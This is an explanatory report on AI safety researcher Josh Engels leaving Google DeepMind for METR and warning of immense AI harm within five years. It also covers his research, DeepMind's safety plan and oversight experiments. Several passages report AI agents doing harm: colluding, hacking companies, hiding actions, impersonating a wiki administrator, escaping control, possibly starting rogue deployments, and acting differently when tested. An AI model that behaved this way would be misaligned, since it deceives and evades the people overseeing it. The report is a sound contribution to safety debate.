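# Josh Engels's warning that AI could cause immense harm within five years

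## Who Josh Engels is and why he left Google DeepMind

Josh Engels is a researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious damage. Until August 2026 he worked at Google DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory that makes the Gemini models. He then moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and explained the move in a post on X on 12 September 2026. The post made the news for its claim that AI could cause immense harm within five years, under headlines such as Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

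Google DeepMind is one of a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Engels had offers from two others: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### From interpretability to stress testing

Engels was a PhD student in the group of Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He studied mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing by examining its insides. The field is needed because developers don't write large AI models line by line. They set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers and use a training procedure to tune them until the outputs are right, which leaves the numbers without labels showing what each one does. Researchers look for patterns of activity that match something a person can name,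 such as a pattern that appears whenever the text is about a certain city. They then alter the pattern to see whether the output changes as expected.

He then joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist on its AGI Safety and Alignment team. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though researchers disagree on the exact threshold. The team is the lab's main group for technical work on severe harms from AI. Besides interpretability, it works on amplified oversight, which means methods that help people judge AI work that is too long or difficult for them to check unaided.

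Alignment, the other word in the team's name, means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A travel assistant is aligned in this sense if it books the cheap flight you asked for and checks with you before buying a nonrefundable ticket. A misaligned system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. For example, if you tell an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision) to clear your inbox by noon, it might delete all the unread messages, a method you would never have accepted. A system can be misaligned without being conscious or bearing anyone ill will.

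The "reliably" in the definition of alignment is hard to achieve, because a model that has behaved well in every test so far may still behave badly in a situation nobody thought to test. The two specialities that MATS lists for Engels at DeepMind approach this problem in different ways.

One was post-training science, the study of what post-training does to a model. A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, developers then reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour until the model becomes a usable assistant or agent. Much of a model's apparent character comes from this stage, and so do some of its faults. If developers reward whatever looks like success, for example, a model can learn to make its work look successful.

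The other was alignment stress testing, in which researchers try to make a seemingly well-behaved model misbehave. They might give it a goal that it can reach only by breaking a rule, or make it seem that nobody is watching. The profile also lists AI control and monitoring as a focus of his. Researchers in this area assume that a model may be misaligned whatever its developers intended, so they build checks to catch or block misbehavior.

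Engels's job was to make well-behaved models misbehave, so he is in a good position to judge how robust their good behaviour is. His background helps him less in judging how fast AI will improve over five years, which depends on chips, money and how useful AI turns out to be in AI research. An alignment researcher at a frontier lab sees more of these factors than an outsider does, but they aren't his speciality.

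### Why he left

Engels wrote that he had left DeepMind three weeks earlier, which puts his departure at around 22 August. Kanchwala (2026), citing the post in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that the decision surprised some of Engels's friends and family. He had enjoyed working there, but he turned down Anthropic and OpenAI and went to METR because he thinks the stakes are now so high. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), also reports when he left, which companies he turned down and why he chose METR.

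He was blunter in an interview, where he said, "There are no adults in the room." *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reprints the line and reports that he had become increasingly convinced that the people building AI do not have the situation under control, and that money and competition are driving everyone. His post also criticizes the whole industry. He wrote that all the AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, without distinguishing Google DeepMind from its rivals.

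Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. No human has been able to match chess programs for many years, but those programs cannot draft a letter or diagnose a rash. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in medicine, engineering, business strategy and persuasion as well. The term is used a little loosely, and Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes it as "an AI system much smarter than any human", without requiring superiority in each field.

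Engels worries that the harm could come through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A model in this loop writes code, runs experiments and helps train its successor. In weaker forms of the loop, engineers still choose the direction while AI does a growing share of the labour. In the strongest form, people have little left to do. Engels thinks a safe version could bring enormous benefits, Kanchwala notes, so his objection is to starting the loop before anyone knows how to make it safe.

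Engels passed over two companies that sell AI models and went to METR, a nonprofit that has none to sell. That is decent evidence that he means what he wrote, though not that he is right. 刘 reports that some people in the industry suspect talk of catastrophe is partly marketing, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. That suspicion fits Engels badly given his choice. METR is not perfectly disinterested either, because demand for an evaluator grows with worry about what it evaluates.

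His plans at METR follow from the complaint. He intends to study where misalignment comes from during training, test whether existing safeguards are adequate, and examine whether the industry is on course to solve alignment. The first two resemble his work at DeepMind. The third would be hard to do from inside one company, whose staff know their own models far better than their competitors'. He also wants companies to be more open about incidents in which AI systems stray from their instructions, and International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) describes investigating such incidents as part of his new job.

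### What METR does

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, founded it. METR needs a company's consent to inspect its unreleased models because METR is not a regulator and has no power to compel access.

In the simplest kind of evaluation, the evaluator gives a model a task, such as repairing a piece of software, and the tools a person would have, then records whether it succeeds. In other evaluations, evaluators check how the model behaves, such as whether it cheated or hid something from the people supervising it.

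METR's *Progress Report* (2025) divides the organisation's work into three parts. Its risk assessments estimate how likely people are to lose control of a frontier AI system in the near term, across the whole industry. Its capabilities research measures what models can do on their own, including how much of AI research they can automate, which matters most for recursive self-improvement. In its monitoring work, METR studies how well automated monitors (usually other AI models that read an agent's activity) catch bad behaviour.

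The risk assessments produced their first large result before Engels arrived. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, that agents at work inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing about it. METR did not report that any agents had done this. But the conclusion does show that METR already took Engels's kind of worry seriously when he joined.

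METR's more recent work is close to Engels's old speciality. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models for misalignment, and METR says they found new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. It has also begun to address lawmakers directly. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about incidents involving AI agents.

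### September 2026

Engels's post was one of several public warnings within a week, and the press mostly covered them together. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported this the next morning. Coxon said he had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and he accused both companies of caring more about beating competitors than about safety.

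Joe Benton wrote about his own departure on Friday 11 September. He had led an Anthropic team that studied how people can supervise AI systems more intelligent than themselves. He had left about two weeks earlier and was also moving to METR. Benton writes that he had meant to explain himself later, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more at once. The same day, International Business Times reported that Benton and Engels had both given interviews to NBC News about their moves, so Engels's change of employer was already public when he posted about it.

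刘 dates Engels's announcement to 13 September, but it was posted at 21:45 UTC on Saturday 12 September, according to the identification number in the link Kanchwala provides, since X encodes the time of posting in that number. It was already Sunday morning in Beijing, which probably explains the later date. On the same Saturday, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up.

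On Monday 14 September, Bilal Chughtai, who had researched AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, announced on X that he too had resigned, and warned that time to avoid a catastrophe might be running out. He had left in July, according to his LinkedIn profile, as cited in Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026).

Chughtai left in July, Engels around 22 August, Benton near the end of August and Coxon on 8 September, though headlines about researchers quitting made this look like a sudden walkout. Their public posts did come in a burst, and Benton says Coxon's post prompted his own. It is harder to attribute the other three's decisions to leave to Coxon, because they made them before he resigned. Those decisions are therefore somewhat better evidence of separate judgments than the posts are, but they hardly represent four independent opinions.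 All four researchers had worked at frontier labs, three of them in safety research, a small field whose members read the same papers and follow the same incidents.

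## What Engels warned of and how he argues for it

Engels argues that AI systems have a frighteningly high chance of causing immense harm within the next five years. He thinks the chance is hard to quantify, but high enough to make this the most pressing problem in the world. His reason is that AI companies want to use AI to build better AI, and nobody knows how to do that safely.

### What he said

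Most news stories paraphrase the post or translate it into Chinese, so only a few phrases appear in his original English. The table shows how closely the wording of each main claim matches his.

| Subject | Wording | Status | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the harm | "immense harm" | His English | Hindustan Times |
| Its likelihood | Frighteningly high (高得吓人) | Translated from a Chinese quotation | IT之家 |
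| Precision | Real, but hard to quantify | English paraphrase | Kanchwala |
| Priority | The most pressing problem globally | English paraphrase | Kanchwala |
| Losing control of AI | A chance of more than 20% | Chinese paraphrase | 刘 |
| Trend in alignment | Models seem to be getting less aligned | Chinese paraphrase | 刘 |

The paraphrases sometimes differ. Hindustan Times quotes "immense harm", but Kanchwala writes "serious harm", which is weaker. A cyberattack that closed a few hospitals for a week would be serious, but few people would call it immense. 刘 gives the milder version of the claim about priority, that AI risk should be one of the world's most important problems rather than the most important.

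The last two rows of the table need more caution. 刘 takes the line about there being no adults in the room from an interview with an unnamed media outlet, and gives no source for the 20% figure or the trend. Both could come from the NBC News interview that International Business Times mentions. As they stand, they are Yicai's account of what Engels thinks.

The claim about the trend was also mistranslated. 刘 writes that models are becoming more 不一致, which normally means "inconsistent", but uses the standard Chinese term for alignment elsewhere in the article. The intended meaning is almost certainly "misaligned", because the next sentence lists cases of models misbehaving. If Engels does believe that models are becoming more misaligned, that is a stronger claim than anything in his post, where he says only that current systems aren't aligned enough. Systems that fall short today might still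 be good enough by the time it matters if they improve every year, but not if they get worse.

Engels's 20% figure is for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer stop or correct AI systems. He attaches no deadline to it, so it isn't an estimate for the next five years. If the 20% covers the next 30 years and the risk is the same every year, the chance of losing control in the first five years is 1 − 0.8^(5/30), or about 4%. If it covers only the next ten years, the five-year chance is about 11%. Engels may expect most of the risk to come early, which would raise both numbers. Immense harm also doesn't require loss of control, since a person could use a perfectly obedient AI to help make a weapon.

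Engels says he has held this view for a long time and that recent events made him more worried. So the 20% can't have come from the incidents he cites in the post.

### What he left open

Engels doesn't say what kind of harm he means, how large it would have to be, or how likely it is. "Immense" could describe an attack on power grids that kills thousands of people, a pandemic that kills millions, or human extinction. A forecaster who wanted to check the claim in September 2031 would first have to decide how much harm counts as immense.

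Because Engels doesn't specify the size of the harm, "frighteningly high" is hard to turn into a number. How frightening a probability is depends on the outcome. A 1% chance of an event that kills 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, which is bad, but many ordinary hazards are worse. A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who means extinction could reasonably call a 1% chance frighteningly high and consider the risk the world's most pressing problem, but someone who means 10,000 deaths would need a far higher probability to justify the same words.

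His former employer, Google DeepMind, has used similarly loose language. Fortune (2025) reports that the company's 145-page paper on AI safety uses the term "severe harm" and does not specify how AGI might lead to human extinction. The paper does divide the risks into four categories: misalignment; misuse, in which a person uses AI to do damage; mistakes, in which the AI causes harm without knowing it; and structural risks, which come from many people and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault. Engels's argument is almost entirely about misalignment, but his headline claim about "AI systems" causing harm is broad enough to cover other categories.

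A reader can't tell from the post whether Engels disagrees with someone who puts the risk at 2%. Some vagueness is reasonable in a short post about a new job, and a precise figure could have given a false impression of accuracy. He admits the chance is hard to quantify.

### How headlines changed the warning

The headline of Kanchwala's article attributes the words "AI has the potential to kill us all" to two Google DeepMind researchers, but only one of them said this. In the article, Kanchwala places the quotation above the passage on Bilal Chughtai and covers Engels separately, under a line about serious harm in the next five years. Anyone who read only the headline would think Engels had predicted, or at least warned of, human extinction.

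Reuters correctly attributed "kill all humans" to a single former DeepMind employee. Axios had quoted Jacob Coxon's nearly identical "could kill us all" the week before. By the time Engels's post reached most newspapers, journalists already had a story about researchers who quit and warn of extinction, and they could easily fit him into it.

IT之家 changed the warning in another way. Its headline ends with the claim that we may have run out of time, but the article quotes Engels saying something much milder, "I think we need more time." IT之家 can't have confused him with Chughtai, who did warn that time might be running out, because it last updated the article before Chughtai posted.

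Engels may well think that extinction is possible, since the worry is common among people who work on AI safety and, according to Kanchwala, he says that a misaligned loop of AI improving AI could be catastrophic. But predicting extinction within five years requires much more evidence than predicting immense harm in that time, because immense harm also includes many outcomes far less severe than extinction. Showing that extinction by 2031 is very unlikely would therefore not refute him.

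### The argument

Engels bases his argument on what AI companies are trying to do and how their current systems behave. Kanchwala's paraphrase of the post contains five claims. This report adds the numbering, and Engels did not present the claims as a formal proof.

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement.
2. A safe version of that process could bring enormous benefits.
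3. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably safe enough for it.
4. Recent incidents show that current systems are not aligned enough to go through it safely.
5. A misaligned self-improvement loop could be catastrophic.

The claim about what companies want is the easiest to support. Benton makes it too, and links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own pages about AI research done by AI. "All AI companies", as IT之家 quotes Engels in Chinese, is too broad if taken literally, since many companies sell AI for transcribing meetings or reading X-rays and have no such plans. He presumably means the frontier labs. His argument also requires these companies to succeed at least partly, and wanting to build something doesn't show that they can.

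The potential benefits of recursive self-improvement make it more likely that someone will start it before the safety problem is solved. It could speed up medicine, energy research and much else, so a company that thinks it has a 90% chance of getting the process right may be tempted to go ahead.

According to IT之家, Engels warns that recursive self-improvement becomes dangerous if alignment fails to keep up with capabilities. On this view, the danger depends on how fast the two advance relative to each other, so even slow progress in AI could be dangerous if alignment research moved more slowly still.

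As evidence that current systems fall short, Engels lists recent cases of models colluding with one another, hacking into companies, hiding what they did and manipulating people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes a case that fits, in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board to work on tasks together, and impersonated one of its administrators by swapping a Latin letter for an almost identical Cyrillic one. Engels concedes that the individual incidents weren't especially dangerous, but argues that systems which do such things are not reliable enough to help train their successors. A handful of incidents can support that, because a single counterexample refutes a claim of perfect reliability, though they can't establish how often the systems fail or how low the failure rate would have to be.

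### How a small flaw could grow

Press accounts of the post don't explain how misalignment would turn a self-improvement loop into a catastrophe, so the following is a reconstruction of how it could happen.

Suppose a company uses Model A to help train Model B. Model A writes practice problems, grades Model B's answers and writes some of the tests used to decide whether Model B is ready for use. But Model A's own training left it with a flaw, and it gives a software repair full marks if the error message has disappeared, even if the bug is still there. Model B therefore learns that hiding an error gets the same marks as fixing it. Model B is also more capable than Model A, so it hides errors better.

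Model B then helps train Model C and rewards it for the same trick. Model C finds versions of the trick that neither earlier model would have produced. The company's engineers see test scores rise with each generation but miss the problem, because Model A and Model B wrote many of the tests and have the same blind spot. In a worse variant, a model that has acquired a goal of its own deliberately trains its successor to share it.

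Flaws can also pass through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers found that misalignment could pass between models in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models, so a company could reduce this risk by having an unrelated model write the data. The experiment doesn't show that a trait gets stronger with every generation.

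Whether it gets stronger is the crux, and a simple model makes clear why. Let m be the share of tasks on which one generation misbehaves. The share for the next generation is then

m(next) = r × m + e

Here r is how much of the old flaw carries over after developers have tried to remove it, and e is the new misbehaviour that each round of training introduces. If m starts at 1% and training introduces no new flaws, then after ten generations the model misbehaves on about 58% of tasks when r is 1.5, and on about 0.001% when r is 0.5. With new flaws of 0.2% per generation and r still at 0.5, the rate settles at e / (1 − r), which is 0.4%.

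Engels's premises don't establish that r is greater than 1. Developers lower r when they retrain models to fix faults they find, and more capable models may lower it further if they are better at finding faults in their successors. Rewarding models for looking good to an imperfect grader raises r. Even a flaw that stays constant can become more dangerous, because later models do more important work. A coding assistant that fakes one repair in 250 is a nuisance, but a system that does so while running an AI company's security might leave open the hole through which another system escapes.

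### What his own research adds

How much of a flaw survives depends on whether people can find it. Engels worked on that question at MIT before he joined DeepMind, and two of his studies there, both from 2025, bear on his claim that nobody knows how to make systems safe enough.

Subhash Kantamneni, Engels and three colleagues tested a popular interpretability tool in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* When a language model processes a piece of text, its activity at any one stage is a list of thousands of numbers. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, which makes the list almost impossible to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. In its simplest form, training minimises

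‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term punishes errors in rebuilding. The second punishes using many entries at once, with λ setting how strongly. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry will then match one concept that a person can name, such as "French text" or "deception".

Researchers can't easily check that hope directly, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so the team tested whether the tool helped with a practical job. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict a yes-or-no fact about the text, such as whether it is in French. The team built probes on sparse autoencoder entries and compared them with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activity, across 113 datasets. They chose conditions where a good list of concepts should have helped most: very few examples, very uneven classes,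 wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

The team compared the methods as a practitioner would. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on fresh test data, once with only the ordinary methods to choose from and once with the sparse autoencoder probes added. Adding those probes did not consistently improve the results. The autoencoders did better on some datasets. They also seemed good at spotting badly labelled data, but simple methods could match them at that task.

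Later work with sparse autoencoders in 2025 had mixed results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March that simple probes beat them at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and made basic research on them a lower priority. In June, OpenAI researchers had more success. They had trained a model on bad advice in a narrow area and found that it behaved badly in many others. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a pattern of activity, resembling a toxic character, that largely controlled the bad behavior. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it.

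So the tool may be better for discovering unexpected problems than for detecting ones researchers can already describe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested detection, with labelled examples in every dataset. Discovery probably matters more for recursive self-improvement, since nobody has labelled examples of a flaw that no model has shown yet. The study therefore gives Engels's warning only limited support. It showed that people's confidence in one promising method was not justified, but also that simple probes often worked well.

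The other study is closer to the loop he now worries about. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, David Baek, Kantamneni and Max Tegmark asked how often a weaker AI system can successfully supervise a stronger one. They treated supervision as a contest between the two and rated the players with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points.

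The researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive the other. In a debate game, for example, a model argues for a wrong answer and a judge has to recognize that it is wrong. In a coding game, a model hides a backdoor in a program and an overseer tries to find it. They used the results to estimate how success changes as the gap in general ability between the two sides widens.

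They then analysed a plan called nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but every extra step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, ten steps in a row all succeed only about 60% of the time. The team calculated the best number of steps for each game and estimated how often the whole chain would hold when the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer:

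| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These numbers are alarming for anyone hoping to supervise a self-improvement loop this way, and success fell further with larger gaps. But they come from simplified games, and the result depends heavily on how much the rules favour the overseer. A real developer can also look inside the model, run it thousands of times in fake situations, or refuse to deploy it. The estimates also assume that the stronger model is trying to win, which an aligned model would not do. They are better read as a reason not to rely only on a chain of AI overseers than as the chance that a real lab would lose control. Still, they are the best quantitative support in Engels's own work for the claim that nobody yet has a dependable method.

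### Where the five years come from

None of the five claims contains a date. The claims that nobody knows how to make the loop safe and that a misaligned loop could be catastrophic would be just as true if companies were 50 years away from starting one. The incidents are dated, but they only show how AI systems behaved in 2026. They are weak evidence of how systems will behave in 2031, when they might be better or worse aligned.

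Engels needs further assumptions to get from the danger to the five-year warning. AI has to take over enough of AI research to start a self-improvement loop well before September 2031. Alignment research has to fall short until then, and companies have to go ahead regardless. The harm also has to occur within the five years, since a misaligned system could behave well for years before doing anything terrible.

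The estimated risk depends heavily on the first of these assumptions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a loop starts in time, a 40% chance that it is misaligned if it does, and a 25% chance that a misaligned loop causes immense harm within the five years. Multiplying the three gives 5%. Someone who agrees with Engels about everything except the speed of AI progress, and puts the first number at 10%, gets 1%, and so could react very differently to his post despite sharing his views about alignment.

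Benton, who is more explicit about timing, expects that people may be sharing the world with AI agents smarter than any human "within the next couple of years", and fears that progress could then become uncontrollable. On that schedule, five years is quite long. Engels may well have a similar schedule in mind, but the forecast is Benton's and doesn't make Engels's warning more precise.

His five-year claim could also come true without any self-improvement loop. Criminals could use an ordinary AI model in a devastating cyberattack, or agents not much more capable than today's could do great damage by accident. These possibilities would add to the 5% in the made-up example. Engels does little to estimate how likely they are, because his argument is about what happens when AI systems start building their successors.

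## What his former Google DeepMind colleagues expect, and when

Several of Engels's former colleagues have given dates, nearly all for the arrival of AGI rather than for harm. Two of Google DeepMind's co-founders expect AGI, by their own definitions, within about three years. Engels's five-year period ends in September 2031, so his timing is not unusual for the lab. These forecasts don't show whether his former colleagues share his fear, because someone can expect AGI in 2029 and also expect people to keep it under control.

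### When the co-founders expect AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, has given 2028 as his median date for AGI since at least 2011. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an interview for Google DeepMind's podcast, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and predicted full AGI within a decade. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

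His odds changed modestly, from even to a little under two to one. But only 13 months of 2026 and 2027 remained when he made the later estimate.

Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, according to Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of the interview. An AI system's weakest abilities determine whether it meets this definition. A model that knows 100 languages would not qualify if it couldn't learn a new office procedure after two demonstrations from a colleague. In the interview, Legg described the models of late 2025 as superhuman in language and general knowledge, but fragile in reasoning, visual understanding and continual learning (picking up new skills over time, as an employee does). In September 2026 he still thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived.

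Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, defines AGI more strictly than Legg, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few humans would pass, so a system could qualify as Legg's minimal AGI years before it met Hassabis's definition.

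Hassabis's dates are close to Legg's. In October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, or roughly October 2028 to October 2029, according to a Wall Street Journal profile cited in *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). In March 2025 he had told NBC News that it would probably take five to ten years, which meant 2030–2035. His forecast changed mostly at the late end, which is now more than five years earlier, while the early end moved up by about a year and a half. It is less clear how his forecast changed between those two dates. The Journal reports that earlier in 2026 he expected AGI in three to five years, but Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite longer windows from that February.

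If Hassabis is right, AGI will arrive between two and three years before Engels's five-year window ends. If minimal AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the gap will be more than three and a half years.

### The lab's plan for keeping AGI safe

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper Google DeepMind released in April 2025, is the fullest account of how the lab hopes to prevent disaster. Rohin Shah, a senior researcher on the lab's AGI safety work, is the first author, and Legg is one of his many co-authors. They are highly uncertain about timing but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They mean AI that would match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, a higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI.

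Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of the AI industry, said AGI was too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. A Google spokesperson replied that the approach could work with more than one definition, according to Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*. That is a fair answer for the defences, many of which would make sense for any capable agent, but it is less convincing for the date, since a forecast needs a clearly defined event.

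Shah and his co-authors concentrate on two of the paper's four kinds of risk, misuse and misalignment. They want to prevent misuse by finding out early which of a model's abilities would be dangerous if misused, then keeping those abilities from people who would misuse them. That involves securing the model against theft, training it to refuse harmful requests, restricting who can use its riskier abilities and monitoring what users do with it.

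Nolan describes this as the focus of the strategy, but the plan for misalignment matters more for Engels's argument. That plan has two lines of defence.

One approach is to train an aligned model in the first place. Developers need to reward the right behaviour, which is hard when they can't judge the model's work. The paper's main answer is amplified oversight. For example, two copies of a model might debate a proposed design for a power station, each pointing out flaws in the other's case until a human engineer can see which is right. Researchers would also search for unusual situations in which the model misbehaves and train it on those, so that it also behaves well outside ordinary use.

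AI control is the other defence, in case training fails. Developers limit what the model can reach, monitor its actions and send suspicious ones to a person for review. Even if its training went badly, a model would need to get past these controls to copy itself to an outside server.

Two layers of protection can be much safer than one if they don't fail together. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that training produces a dangerously misaligned model, and a 10% chance that the controls fail to contain such a model. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. But the second number has to be the failure rate against a model that is trying to escape, which could be far higher than the rate against ordinary mistakes. If it is 50%, the combined risk is 10%. Two people could therefore read the same plan and disagree fivefold about the remaining risk.

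### Why continuity matters

The plan depends on an assumption that Shah and his co-authors call approximate continuity. They expect AI's abilities to grow without sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise smoothly. If they're right, developers can learn something about slightly more capable models by testing their defences on today's models, then fix what fails and repeat the process. If abilities can jump, defences that work perfectly on one model could fail completely on the next.

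Continuity of this kind does not guarantee much time. An improvement that takes a year at the current rate of research would take about five weeks if AI systems multiplied that rate by ten. Progress would be just as smooth relative to the research behind it, but the safety team would have about 47 fewer weeks to work.

The paper treats the kind of loop that worries Engels as a real possibility. It says such a loop could leave very little calendar time to notice and fix problems, and suggests that AI systems may then have to do more of the safety work too. Engels can fully accept the continuity assumption and still be alarmed, because he is arguing only that safety research can't keep pace. Whether it can depends partly on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, and on whether anyone can trust safety research done by a model that might be misaligned.

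Shah and his co-authors present their plan as a roadmap with many unsolved research problems. In April 2025, then, the lab's own safety staff broadly agreed with one of Engels's main premises, that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. But Engels also warns that the work the paper sets out may not be finished in time.

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Shah guessed that there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if the community most worried about the long-term future did nothing extra. That left about a 10% chance that it would, and he gave no timeframe. He was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to develop gradually, so researchers would notice problems and correct them. He was then a PhD student, and the interview took place three years before ChatGPT was released, so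 it is weak evidence of what he thinks in 2026. It is still the clearest example among Engels's former colleagues of someone expecting the defences to hold because progress is gradual.

### What the lab has published since

In September 2025 Google DeepMind released a third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The new version covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A self-improvement loop would start with this internal use, probably months before the public saw the models. The policy is a step towards addressing Engels's concern, though the company wrote it and can change it.

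Three months later, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced a change of direction in the lab's work on interpretability, one of the plan's supporting technologies. Neel Nanda wrote it with Engels, Bilal Chughtai and other members of the interpretability team, which had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would instead choose problems that matter for making AGI go well, try the simplest method that might work, and check progress on tasks with measurable results.

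One of their examples shows how a technique can be useful without anyone understanding the whole model. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better because of it. Researchers at Anthropic found internal patterns in a Claude model that were linked to recognising tests, then suppressed those patterns and checked whether the model behaved worse.

The change can support optimism or pessimism. An optimist could say the team was dropping a beautiful but slow project for methods that might help before AGI arrives. To a pessimist, it meant researchers were less likely to be able to guarantee safety by reading a model's goals directly from its internal workings. Nanda had said as much on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that September, calling the most ambitious version of the field probably dead, though he still considered interpretability useful as one safeguard among several.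 I would give more weight to the pessimist's point, because Engels's claim is about reliability, and it is harder to vouch for several imperfect safeguards than for one good proof.

On 16 September 2026, four days after Engels's post, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI directed by Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. In their launch essay, they name cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). They say today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but expect those gaps to close soon. Constantin also reports that, the month before, a DeepMind executive had linked spending on AI to self-improving machines.

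The lab's most senior scientists publicly describe the same danger as Engels in much the same words, but they don't say how likely it is. The institute's essays carry a disclaimer that they shouldn't be read as Google's official view.

### Bilal Chughtai and Robert O'Callahan

Chughtai, who co-wrote the interpretability post, is the former colleague closest to Engels. His warning of 14 September was stronger than Engels's in that it was about extinction, but weaker about the likelihood. He said that AI "has the potential to kill us all", whereas Engels claims that the chance of immense harm is frighteningly high. Kanchwala reports neither a year nor a probability from Chughtai.

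His argument is similar to Engels's. He wrote that AI had advanced at a staggering pace since he entered the field in early 2022, while researchers still knew very little about how to make a system reliably pursue what people want. As an example, he cited OpenAI agents that reportedly escaped the company's control and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He presented this as an illustration of what could go wrong if the escaping system were superintelligent, not as a catastrophe in itself.

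Chughtai thinks a bad outcome can still be avoided. He asked AI companies to race less, be more open and coordinate on a pace that society can absorb, which would be pointless if he thought it was already too late. His warning that time might be running out is therefore about what could happen if the companies stay on their current path. A reader who expects them to change course could accept everything he says and still expect a good outcome.

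Robert O'Callahan, another employee who left in September, worked on chips rather than safety. His team was designing hardware to make AI much cheaper and faster, and he had concluded that AI was already advancing too quickly. His resignation letter drew on his Christian faith, and he said that a follower of Jesus should not ignore the effects of his work. According to *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report, he does not consider a superintelligence catastrophe certain, but thinks the risk is real and probably high enough to make pursuing superintelligence in the near future inherently irresponsible.

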